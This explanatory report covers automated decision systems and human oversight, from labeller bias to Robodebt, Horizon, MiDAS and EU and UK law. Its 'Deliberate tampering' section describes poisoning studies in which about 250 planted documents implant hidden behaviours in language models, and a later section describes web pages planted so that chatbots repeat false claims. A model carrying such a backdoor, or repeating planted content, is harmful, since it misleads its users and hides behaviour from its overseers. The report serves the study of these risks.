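Attitudes to AI mattered more. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about AI and automation. Those who viewed AI favourably missed more of its errors and were less accurate overall, while sceptics rejected more suggestions, including some correct ones. The researchers did not assign these attitudes at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the result. But a company that recruits AI enthusiasts to check its labels should probably expect them to miss more of the system's errors.

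Labellers' accuracy also varied with their backgrounds, even after the study adjusted for their attitudes and time spent. Men were more accurate than women, and people aged 35 to 54 were more accurate than younger adults. Black participants accepted more wrong figures than Asian American participants, the comparison group. The study did not adjust for education or experience with such tables, so background itself may not have caused these differences.

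The figures in this experiment had right answers, but some labels depend on judgment, such as whether a comment is abusive. For these, the choice of labellers can determine the answer. Suppose 30% of one group and 80% of another find a phrase abusive. If the first group supplies 70% of the labellers, 45% of all labellers will call the phrase abusive and the majority label will be "acceptable". With equal numbers from each group, 55% will call it abusive and the majority label will be "abusive". A developer who keeps only the majority label also discards the evidence of disagreement.

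Beck and colleagues recommend a varied group of labellers. They also propose that one person could judge whether a suggested label is wrong while another corrects it, so nobody would save effort by accepting a bad label.

### Deliberate tampering

Some people add material to training data to change a model. In 2016, users of the message board 4chan flooded Microsoft's chatbot Tay with offensive messages, which became part of its training data. Lum and Isaac recount that Tay was posting similar messages within a day and that its account went offline.

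Officials can also tamper with the records they keep. Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation in which police officers recorded crimes as less or more serious than they were. Adding 10% more crimes to the data was enough to noticeably change a prediction model, while removing crimes had a noticeable effect only when many were removed.

A small number of planted documents can influence a large language model, even though it learns from a vast amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. In every size of model, 250 documents were enough to implant a hidden behaviour, although the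 largest was trained on over 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest.

For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed percentage, such as 0.1%, which for this model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length. This study is only loosely comparable to the police simulation, because it measured one behaviour that appears only in particular circumstances, while the simulation measured a general shift in a model's estimates. Such a behaviour is hard to find by testing because the model otherwise acts normally.

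The model in the main experiment produced only harmless gibberish. Anthropic cautions that the result may not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviours, which researchers had earlier found harder to implant. It also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into the training data, rather than writing enough of them. Further training on clean text weakened the effect somewhat.

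*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites work showing that planted text can get through realistic web-crawling systems, so the difficulty of getting text into training data is not a complete defence. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that a model's sensitivity to poisoning depends on its size and how far training has progressed, which suggests that the figure of 250 is not universal.

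*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested something closer to political or commercial influence, using planted contributions to public discussions that favoured one answer over another. At the highest dose, the smallest model's preference for the planted answer rose from 55% to 74%. The further training that chatbots receive removed about 60% of the effect in the smallest model and more than 85% in the two largest. This trend is encouraging, but the two largest models had about a billion parameters, far fewer than a leading chatbot, so the effect on commercial systems remains uncertain.

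### Websites written to influence chatbots

People already write web pages to change what chatbots tell their users. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers that discusses planting false text for AI systems to collect. Such groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, recalls a BBC journalist who got ChatGPT to repeat to other users his made-up claim that he was a champion hot dog eater.

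These cases are good evidence that outsiders can influence a model's answers, but poor evidence that they have influenced its training. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so a planted page can change an answer without entering the training data. AI search summaries are designed to work this way, and the journalist's false claim probably reached ChatGPT through a search too.

The same caution applies to a shopping test that Landymore reports. Researchers at the company Podqi asked chatbots where to buy 151 brands, and found risky websites in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. More than half of the answers that showed a risky site recommended it. Many of these sites imitated real shops. They may have been meant to deceive people, and the chatbots may have picked them up by accident.

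An investigator could tell which explanation is right by asking the same question with web search switched off. If the false claim disappears, it came from the search, and the chatbot's owner can block the page. If it remains, the model has probably learned it, and deleting the page will not remove it from the model.

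## Findings of official inquiries into failed systems

People who shape a system's label, threshold or training data seldom disclose it, so outsiders usually have to infer their influence from the system's outputs. A public inquiry, however, can order officials to hand over emails and can question them under oath. The inquiry into Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare debts, received over 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Such records are good evidence of what officials wanted, who warned them and who could have stopped the system.

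Official inquiries are poor evidence of how often automated systems fail, because governments hold them after disasters. Ten disasters would be a failure rate of 50% among 20 systems but 0.5% among 2,000, and no inquiry counts the systems that worked. An email that predicted trouble also looks more damning in hindsight, but nobody collects the equally worried emails about systems that turned out well.

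### How Robodebt calculated a false debt

Australia pays unemployment and student benefits every fortnight and reduces them according to what the person earned in that fortnight. The tax office's records often gave only a yearly total. Robodebt, which the Department of Human Services began in 2015, compared those records with the earnings people had reported to the department. If they disagreed and the person did not supply payslips, the department divided the yearly total into equal fortnightly amounts, a method called income averaging.

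Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 in that fortnight. Mia, a student, earns nothing from July to December and claims the full amount. In January she starts a full-time job and stops claiming. Her employer reports that she earned $26,000 in the tax year, which runs from July to June.

| Per fortnight | July–December (13 fortnights) | January–June (13 fortnights) |
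|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $0 | $2,000 |
| Earnings after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit paid | $500 | None claimed |
| Correct benefit | $500 | None claimed |
| Benefit according to averaging | $50 | None claimed |

The $50 comes from applying the benefit rule to earnings that Mia did not have:

500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = 50

The department would conclude that it had overpaid her by $450 in each of 13 fortnights and demand $5,850, although she owes nothing. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report for the inquiry, explains in The Conversation that averaging assumes stable earnings all year. It works especially badly for students because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

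The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that averaging, as the department used it, neither produced accurate results nor complied with the law. The software made no arithmetic errors. A clerk applying the same rule with a calculator would have reached the same false debt, so the fault lay with the people who chose the rule.

Before Robodebt, compliance officers looked into about 20,000 discrepancies a year and could ask an employer for payslips. From July 2016, an online version of the process sent letters automatically, at one stage about 20,000 a week. It left people to explain the discrepancies themselves, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier. Some people had moved house and never saw the letter. If people did not reply, or only confirmed the yearly total, the software averaged that total and raised a debt.

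Removing officers from the process made a bad method cheap enough to use on a huge number of people. The New Daily (2023) reports that more than $750 million was wrongly recovered from 381,000 people. The department later gave staff a larger role but kept averaging incomes, so staff had handled some of the false debts.

### What Australian officials knew

The Royal Commission found that lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised in 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 promised large savings, did not mention averaging and said no new legislation was needed.

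Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, had seen earlier advice that the law would have to change. The commission found that he allowed Cabinet to be misled by not asking why that advice had disappeared. Morrison rejected the finding. Kathryn Campbell, who ran the Department of Human Services, told the commission that leaving out averaging was an oversight. The commission concluded that she had known the proposal was misleading and stayed silent because she knew that the minister wanted it and that it could not save the promised money without averaging.

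Warnings continued after the launch. In 2017 members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled in several individual cases that averaging could not prove a debt. An appeal would have produced a ruling that bound the department in other cases, but the department did not appeal and kept averaging. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government, investigated that year, and the two departments misled the office about their legal advice. In 2018 an outside law firm told the Department of Social Services in a draft that averaging was unlawful, and the department never asked for a final version.

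The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts solely from averaging until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. The Federal Court declared one such debt unlawful the same month. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), from the legal blog barnoldlaw, notes that the commission also criticised the bodies that should have intervened, including the Ombudsman's office.

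Automation bias explains little of this. The online version often had no caseworker who could defer to the software, and the senior officials were not relying on a calculation they believed to be accurate. They had legal advice that the method was wrong, and a savings target that depended on using it. An audit of the code would have found the averaging rule at once, but the emails and testimony were needed to explain why it stayed in use for four years.

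### Horizon's missing money

Self-employed subpostmasters run most of Britain's Post Office branches. From 1999 they had to keep their accounts on Horizon, a computer system supplied by Fujitsu. At the end of each accounting period, they counted their cash and stock and compared them with Horizon's figures. If the branch held less than Horizon showed, the Post Office usually demanded that the subpostmaster pay the difference. It also investigated and prosecuted many subpostmasters itself for theft or false accounting.

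Faults in Horizon made branch accounts show shortages that did not exist. One fault came to light at a Scottish branch in 2015, when a screen failed to close after the subpostmaster recorded a delivery of £8,000 in cash. Each time she pressed the key again, Horizon recorded another delivery. After four entries the accounts showed £32,000, so the branch appeared to be missing £24,000. Fujitsu then found 112 similar incidents over five years. In an older fault, the terminals within a branch failed to copy data to one another, which could make transactions disappear.

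A subpostmaster could not tell from the Horizon screen whether a shortage came from a fault, a miscounted till or a dishonest assistant. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, reports more than 900 convictions between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years. Most of those 90 also came after Horizon was first used in 1996. The yearly average rose from about eight to over 50. This should have prompted questions, though the rise alone could also be explained by a new system that was good at detecting theft.

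Even a reliable system could have produced hundreds of false shortages. If 12,000 branches balanced their accounts every month and Horizon was right 99.9% of the time, it would still be wrong 144 times a year. Courts saw the balances with unexplained shortages, where the errors were concentrated, rather than a random sample of the year's 144,000 balances.

### Staff who could change a branch's accounts

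Subpostmasters had long suspected that somebody else could alter their accounts. In 2015 the Post Office told the BBC that neither it nor Fujitsu could edit or remove transactions once a branch had recorded them. This was false, and in December 2019 the High Court found that Fujitsu staff could insert, edit and delete transactions without the subpostmaster's knowledge. In the older version of Horizon, they could make an entry look like the subpostmaster's own.

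Records show that people at both the Post Office and Fujitsu knew that new figures could be written into branch accounts. Notes of a 2010 meeting between their staff record a discussion of correcting a fault this way, and include a warning that it could raise questions about "tampering". The accountants Deloitte described the capability in a report to the Post Office in 2014, the year before the denial. In 2013 the Post Office's outside lawyer advised that a Fujitsu engineer who gave evidence for the prosecution had not disclosed faults he knew about. Defendants did not see that advice until 2020.

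This evidence undermines the prosecutions, which depended on the claim that only the subpostmaster could have been responsible for what was in the accounts. It does not prove that remote changes caused most of the shortages. Software faults and ordinary mistakes could have caused many of them, and poor records of Fujitsu's changes make it impossible to count how many came from remote changes.

In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions and called the prosecutions an affront to the conscience of the court. Parliament quashed most of the rest by legislation in May 2024. Ministers accepted that this would probably clear some guilty people, because reviewing each case would have taken years. A public inquiry led by the retired judge Wyn Williams published the first volume of its report in July 2025. It found that Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the older version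 of Horizon could make errors, while the organisation maintained that the system's data was always accurate.

### The presumption that computers work

English law made these denials more harmful. Under a 1984 act, prosecutors could use a computer record only if they showed that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed the requirement in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission, which thought that most computer errors were either obvious or caused by someone entering the wrong data. Courts then returned to the common-law presumption, described in the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), that a computer worked properly unless someone produces evidence that it did not.

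The presumption does not oblige a jury to convict, and a defendant can rebut it, but the evidence needed to do so was in Fujitsu's fault logs. Seema Misra, a subpostmaster whom a jury convicted of theft in 2010, asked repeatedly for Horizon's data and did not receive the disclosure she needed. The screen fault that duplicated cash deliveries also shows that the Law Commission's reasoning was wrong, because the fault was not obvious to the subpostmaster and the wrong data came from the software's response to a keypress.

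In January 2025 the ministry asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption. Mayer Brown describes proposals to keep it for some material, and the consultation focused mainly on more complex software. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, urged the ministry to take computer evidence seriously and discussed both the 1984 requirement and the presumption that replaced it. Restoring that requirement would be difficult because a prosecutor can hardly certify every phone and server used to send a text message.

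Solicitors Journal still described the presumption as current law after the inquiry published its first volume. In September 2026 the ministry's page listed the call for evidence as closed and announced no change. The presumption therefore appears to have remained in force in late 2026, though a closed consultation page does not prove this.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced software called MiDAS in 2013 that could find a claimant guilty of fraud without anyone reading the file. Bridge Michigan describes it as "designed to operate without human oversight". If a claimant's records did not match an employer's, MiDAS sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used, and treated a failure to reply as an admission. The penalty could be four times the alleged overpayment, so someone accused of taking $1,000 could owe $5,000.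 Claimants who sued said the software also spread their earnings evenly over a quarter, much as Robodebt spread earnings over a year.

Between late 2013 and mid-2015 the system flagged 53,633 cases of fraud, and a state review of some of them found that 93% were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). That is the share of accusations that were wrong, not the false positive rate, which would be much lower. The agency finished a larger review in 2017:

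| How the agency had found fraud | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Cases with human involvement had about half the error rate of those without it, but staff did not handle a random selection of cases and may have had clearer ones. The 44% error rate in the cases they handled also suggests that this kind of review worked poorly.

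Many reversals did not lead to a refund because the state had never collected the penalty. In a progress report, the State of Michigan (2017) said that it owed money in 13% of the reversed cases and had paid out $722,093. That figure leaves out other harms an accusation of fraud can cause, such as bankruptcy or a lost job offer. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit by claimants.

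### Nationality in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority used a model to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of being wrong, and staff checked those with the highest scores. Until 2018, the model's inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. Foreign parents needed legal residence to qualify, but the tax authority could have checked this directly instead of treating foreign nationality as a sign of risk.

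The regulator's finding does not show how many parents would have escaped investigation without that input. Reporters could test the effect of single inputs in Rotterdam's welfare model because they had the model itself. Amnesty International reports in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that staff who checked a high-scoring application were not told why its score was high. They had little to weigh against the score, and people in the same position followed wrong advice in the experiments.

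The model selected only some of the victims. Fraud investigators also targeted whole childcare agencies and stopped the benefits of every parent who used them, because they assumed most were cheating. How much parents then had to repay depended largely on how the tax authority interpreted the law. If a parent had received €10,000 and could not prove that she had paid her own €200 share, the authority demanded the full €10,000. The highest administrative court upheld this approach until 2019.

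A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that ministers, parliament and the courts had all contributed to an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned a month later. Tens of thousands of parents have since qualified for compensation. Removing nationality from the model would have made the selection fairer, but parents selected for review would still have faced financial ruin over a missing receipt.

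### Diella and the investigation of its makers

Unlike the other cases, Albania's Diella has so far drawn accusations but no findings. It began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people use government services online. That September the prime minister, Edi Rama, made it a "minister" and promised that public tenders would be "100% free of corruption", as AP reported. The presidential decree on the new government gave Rama responsibility for Diella, according to Tirana Times (2025), so a human politician was legally in charge from the start.

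Albania's National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built Diella with Microsoft's help. In December 2025 the country's special anti-corruption prosecutors took action against eight people in an investigation of the agency's tenders. A court put the agency's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy under house arrest. Albanian Daily News' *SPAK Place AKSHI Director Under House Arrest* reports that prosecutors were examining 12 tenders, mainly for maintaining government servers, and suspected that the bidders had dictated the criteria.

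Prosecutors allege that senior officials rigged tenders for a criminal group and took kickbacks, some of it cash in wine boxes, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). They also suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew appeals against more than a dozen tenders. IntelliNews adds that the contract to develop Diella, the AI minister, was not among the suspect tenders. Nobody has alleged that Diella helped rig any tenders.

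Karçanaj said in a May 2026 interview that officials need contacts to do their work and that these do not amount to criminal liability (Vox News, *Contacts cannot be converted into criminal liability*, 2026). She called her relationship with Ergys Agasi, a businessman prosecutors accuse of leading the group, "correct". Rama has praised the agency, according to Balkanweb. He did not object to an investigation, but said there had been a rush to arrest Karçanaj and she was entitled to the presumption of innocence.

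By August 2026 the director, her deputy and two company owners faced charges, but prosecutors had not indicted any of them, and courts had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania's Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026) reported that Agasi, who had avoided arrest in December, was in custody by the end of that month. By 10 November the continuing investigation had widened to a former head of the intelligence service, who faced two further charges, according to Albanian Daily News' *Former Albanian Intelligence Chief Faces Two Additional Charges in AKSHI Investigation* (2026). House arrest, seizures and charges do not establish guilt.

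No one has properly tested Rama's promise either. In January 2026 Koha's *Albania created “Diella” to fight corruption*, summarising a *New York Times* report, wrote that Diella was helping people apply for documents and was expected to assess bids later. It also cites German foreign policy experts who believed that the AI ministry had already made tender decisions more efficient and impartial. Their view is hard to reconcile with the fact that Diella was not yet assessing bids. In August the government had still not fully explained how it would oversee the bids.

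Alfapress' *New York Times* raises the question of whether a developer could program an AI minister to ignore evidence of corruption. The alleged scheme would not have needed such programming. Suppose a tender requires five years' experience with one model of server, and only one company has it. Software that applied the criteria consistently would pick that company every time, and a rival who had been frightened into withdrawing would not appeal.

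## Legal tests of whether a person made the decision

An Albanian decree made the prime minister responsible for Diella, but a person can be responsible for a decision without having made it. Several laws give people extra rights only if software alone decided their case. If the invented city's software stops Ana's payments by itself, she can demand that a person look at her file. But if a caseworker pressed "accept" first, the city can reply that a person has already looked at it.

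Organisations therefore have a reason to put a person at the end of the process, regardless of what that person does. A caseworker who spends one minute on each flag can approve 400 in a working day, at a small fraction of the cost of 400 proper reviews. Courts and regulators have to decide how much a person must do before the decision counts as theirs.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law with adequate safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their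 side and contest the decision.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that estimate how likely people are to repay. After a lender turned a woman down, she asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at her score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that the lenders made the decisions, a defence that the word "solely" left open.

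In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The EU court also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA, which calculated the score, would not have to explain it, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know how the score was calculated.

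According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025), the ruling applies even if the person at the lender has real power to decide otherwise. A lender therefore has a weak defence if it relies on a right to override that nobody uses.

The court did not say how to measure a lender's reliance on a score, and the rate at which loan officers agree with the score can overstate its influence. Suppose a loan officer refuses 95 of 100 applicants with low scores. If she would have refused 90 of those 95 based on their bank statements alone, the score added five refusals, but if she would have refused only 40, it added 55. The lender's records look the same in both cases. Researchers in the Dane County trial could separate agreement from influence because they hid the recommendation in half of the hearings, but a court seldom has such a comparison.

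Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending it in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early draft by the member states dropped the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The member states agreed their negotiating position on the package on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that three-way talks come next, so the original Article 22 still applies.

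### Uber's reviewers

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber said that its staff had investigated and made the decisions, and a lower court had accepted this account. The appeal court rejected it because Uber had not shown that the staff's role was more than symbolic. The court noted a lack of evidence about the reviewers' expertise and about whether anyone had spoken with the drivers.

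The SCHUFA ruling depended on how much the score influenced the outcome, whereas the Uber ruling depended on what the reviewers did. The difference matters when a good system has careful reviewers. The two invented offices both had a 1.8% override rate, but one caught nearly every error and the other almost none. A court that looked only at how often reviewers agreed with the system would treat the offices alike, while a court that asked for evidence of the review might tell them apart.

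The Amsterdam court also held Uber's limited explanation against it. Drivers could not see how the review was done, so they could hardly have proved that it lacked substance. British subpostmasters, by contrast, needed evidence from Fujitsu's logs to challenge Horizon.

### The British and Californian tests

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the use of software to evaluate a person's characteristics or behaviour. The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations about what qualifies.

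The same Act loosened the rules on automation, so organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they inform the people affected and let them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

California's privacy agency adopted a more specific test in 2025. Its rules cover software that replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgment in significant decisions, such as those about loans, housing and jobs. Human review takes the software outside the rules only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Businesses already using the technology have until January 2027 to comply.

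Suppose Ana's caseworker has full authority to override the system, but accepts nearly every flag and suspends her payments without opening her payslips. California's rules apply to businesses and not to cities, but the comparison still shows how the tests differ:

| Test | What matters most | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| SCHUFA | How strongly the outcome depends on the score | Automated |
| Uber | Whether the organisation can show a review that was more than symbolic | Automated, unless the city has other evidence of a review |
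| UK | Whether human involvement was meaningful | Probably automated, though "meaningful" has no definition |
| California | What the reviewer understood, analysed and could change | Automated, because he ignored relevant information |

Suppose he does open the payslips, but because he has read "83, high risk" he looks only for signs of fraud and misses the signs that clear her. He would satisfy the Californian test and probably the British one. The radiologists who followed wrong suggestions had also looked at every mammogram. Both tests can identify a reviewer who does nothing, but they are much less likely to identify one who works through the file under the influence of the score.

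### Article 14 of the AI Act

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to stay alert to the risk that they will follow its output automatically or trust it too much, which the article calls automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to stop the system.

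The provider is the company that develops the system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. High-risk systems include many that select students, rank job applicants, score borrowers or assess benefit claims, as well as safety components of regulated products. The Commission has estimated that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. A few days before the deadline, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set new dates. The stated reasons were that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

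| High-risk systems | When Article 14 applies |
|---|---|
| New systems for sensitive uses, such as hiring or benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| New systems that are, or belong to, regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |
| Other older systems | Only after a significant change in design |

The exemption in the last row could matter for years because it covers later sales of an existing model of a system as well as copies already sold. An employer could buy a hiring tool in 2029 that is exempt from Article 14 if the developer first sold that model before December 2027 and has not significantly redesigned it.

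The 2026 regulation also relaxed a related duty. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support" their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a provider can also avoid Article 14 by deciding for itself that a system for a sensitive use is not high-risk, for example because it only checks an assessment that a person has already completed. Automation bias could still lead that person to change a correct assessment. New York's hiring law has a similar weakness, since employers classify their own tools. The European exception is narrower because it excludes systems that profile people, so a system that produces a score like Ana's would remain high-risk.

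### Who can prevent the bias, and who can prove it

Article 14 puts the duty on the provider, although many causes of automation bias arise at the deployer. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer, such as a benefits office, decides how many files each caseworker gets, how much time they have and whether they must justify an override. A separate article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should have to counter the bias wherever they control its causes.

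They also warn that providers may treat giving notice as enough to meet the duty. A line on the screen that reads "AI can make mistakes" would arguably make the caseworker aware of the problem, but he would still have his sixty files to handle. In the flight experiments, even training people about the bias did not reduce omission errors.

A provider worried about fines could instead encourage operators to doubt every output. Article 14 mentions automation bias but not algorithm aversion, so it gives providers less reason to prevent needless overrides than to prevent overreliance. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that this may be a deliberate choice to tolerate human mistakes as long as people stay in charge. By the break-even formula, the losses from these mistakes could be large if the system is accurate.

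They mainly doubt that anyone could enforce the duty, because awareness is a state of mind and one bad decision rarely proves bias. In the invented experiment, caseworkers got 30 of 100 difficult files wrong without a recommendation and 60 wrong when the recommendation was wrong. If the 30 mistakes they would have made anyway are among the 60, the recommendation caused half of the errors. The office clearly has a problem, but for any one of the 60 claimants, the chance that the recommendation caused the error is only 50%. A court that requires a cause to be more likely than not would have to reject every claim.

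Repeating the decision under experimental conditions would usually cost too much, and there is no standard test for automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on experts who examine the conditions of the review, including what operators had learned about the bias and how long they spent on each case. A log showing that a caseworker closed a 40-page file after eight seconds is good evidence that he did not read it, but it does not show what he would have decided if he had.

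Some decisions also lack an agreed right answer. Suppose a provider promises that its hiring tool will select women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. The tool picks three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75%. This breaks the provider's standard, but the two groups differ by only one person. EU discrimination law has also relied less on such statistics than on context. An overseer who accepts the shortlist may be biased towards the machine or may have judged the process fair.

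### Whether oversight rules protect bad systems

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the policies do harm, because the promise of a human check lets agencies adopt faulty or controversial algorithms and lets both vendors and agencies avoid blame. He proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its proposed oversight works, and submit the justification and evidence for public approval.

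The first part of the argument is too strong as a general rule. Allegheny County's hotline workers caught many scores that were too low, and social workers in the child protection trial did better with a tool than without it. But those workers had information that the tool lacked, and many policies require a reviewer without addressing whether the reviewer will have such information. The second part is harder to test, since nobody can observe which systems agencies would have rejected without an oversight rule. SCHUFA's defence does show how readily a company can claim that a person later in the process made the decision.

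The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, warns in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) against using human oversight as a safety net for defective systems. Where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, it advises deployers to presume that the system is deciding on its own. This is guidance and not a legal interpretation, so it does not settle what counts as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR.

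The report adopts four conditions that oversight must meet to be effective. Systems described earlier failed each of them:

| Condition | Example of failure |
|---|---|
| The system lets the operator intervene | Spanish police could raise a VioGén risk level but not lower it |
| The operator has the information needed to judge the output | Dutch tax staff did not know why an application had a high score |
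| The operator is free to override | Some Polish job centre managers discouraged or forbade changes to a profile |
| The operator's intentions fit the task | Robodebt staff had targets that rewarded the number of debt notices |

These conditions are more useful than a general demand for meaningful involvement because an inspector can check most of them, such as whether a manager banned overrides, without knowing what the caseworker was thinking. But the conditions are necessary, not sufficient. The physicians who received flawed advice from ChatGPT had lower scores even though they could reject the advice, had the patient's details in front of them and had no evident reason to want a wrong diagnosis.

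The EDPS describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they often put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A law requiring a person to approve these decisions would not, by itself, have made them fairer.

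That experiment tested oversight, not the effect of a law. The SCHUFA and Uber rulings are also poor evidence that legal rules improve decisions, because they settle how the law classifies a decision. A lender could start explaining every refusal without changing any. Article 14 is not yet binding, so it cannot have forced any change in decisions, though some companies may have prepared for it early.

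Its staggered start may eventually provide better evidence. Some public authorities will use new systems that must comply from December 2027, while others will keep older systems that have until 2030 to comply. Researchers could compare how often operators in each group correct wrong outputs and how often they change right ones to wrong, before and after December 2027. They would have to allow for differences between the old and new software, and the authorities would have to record which outputs were wrong.
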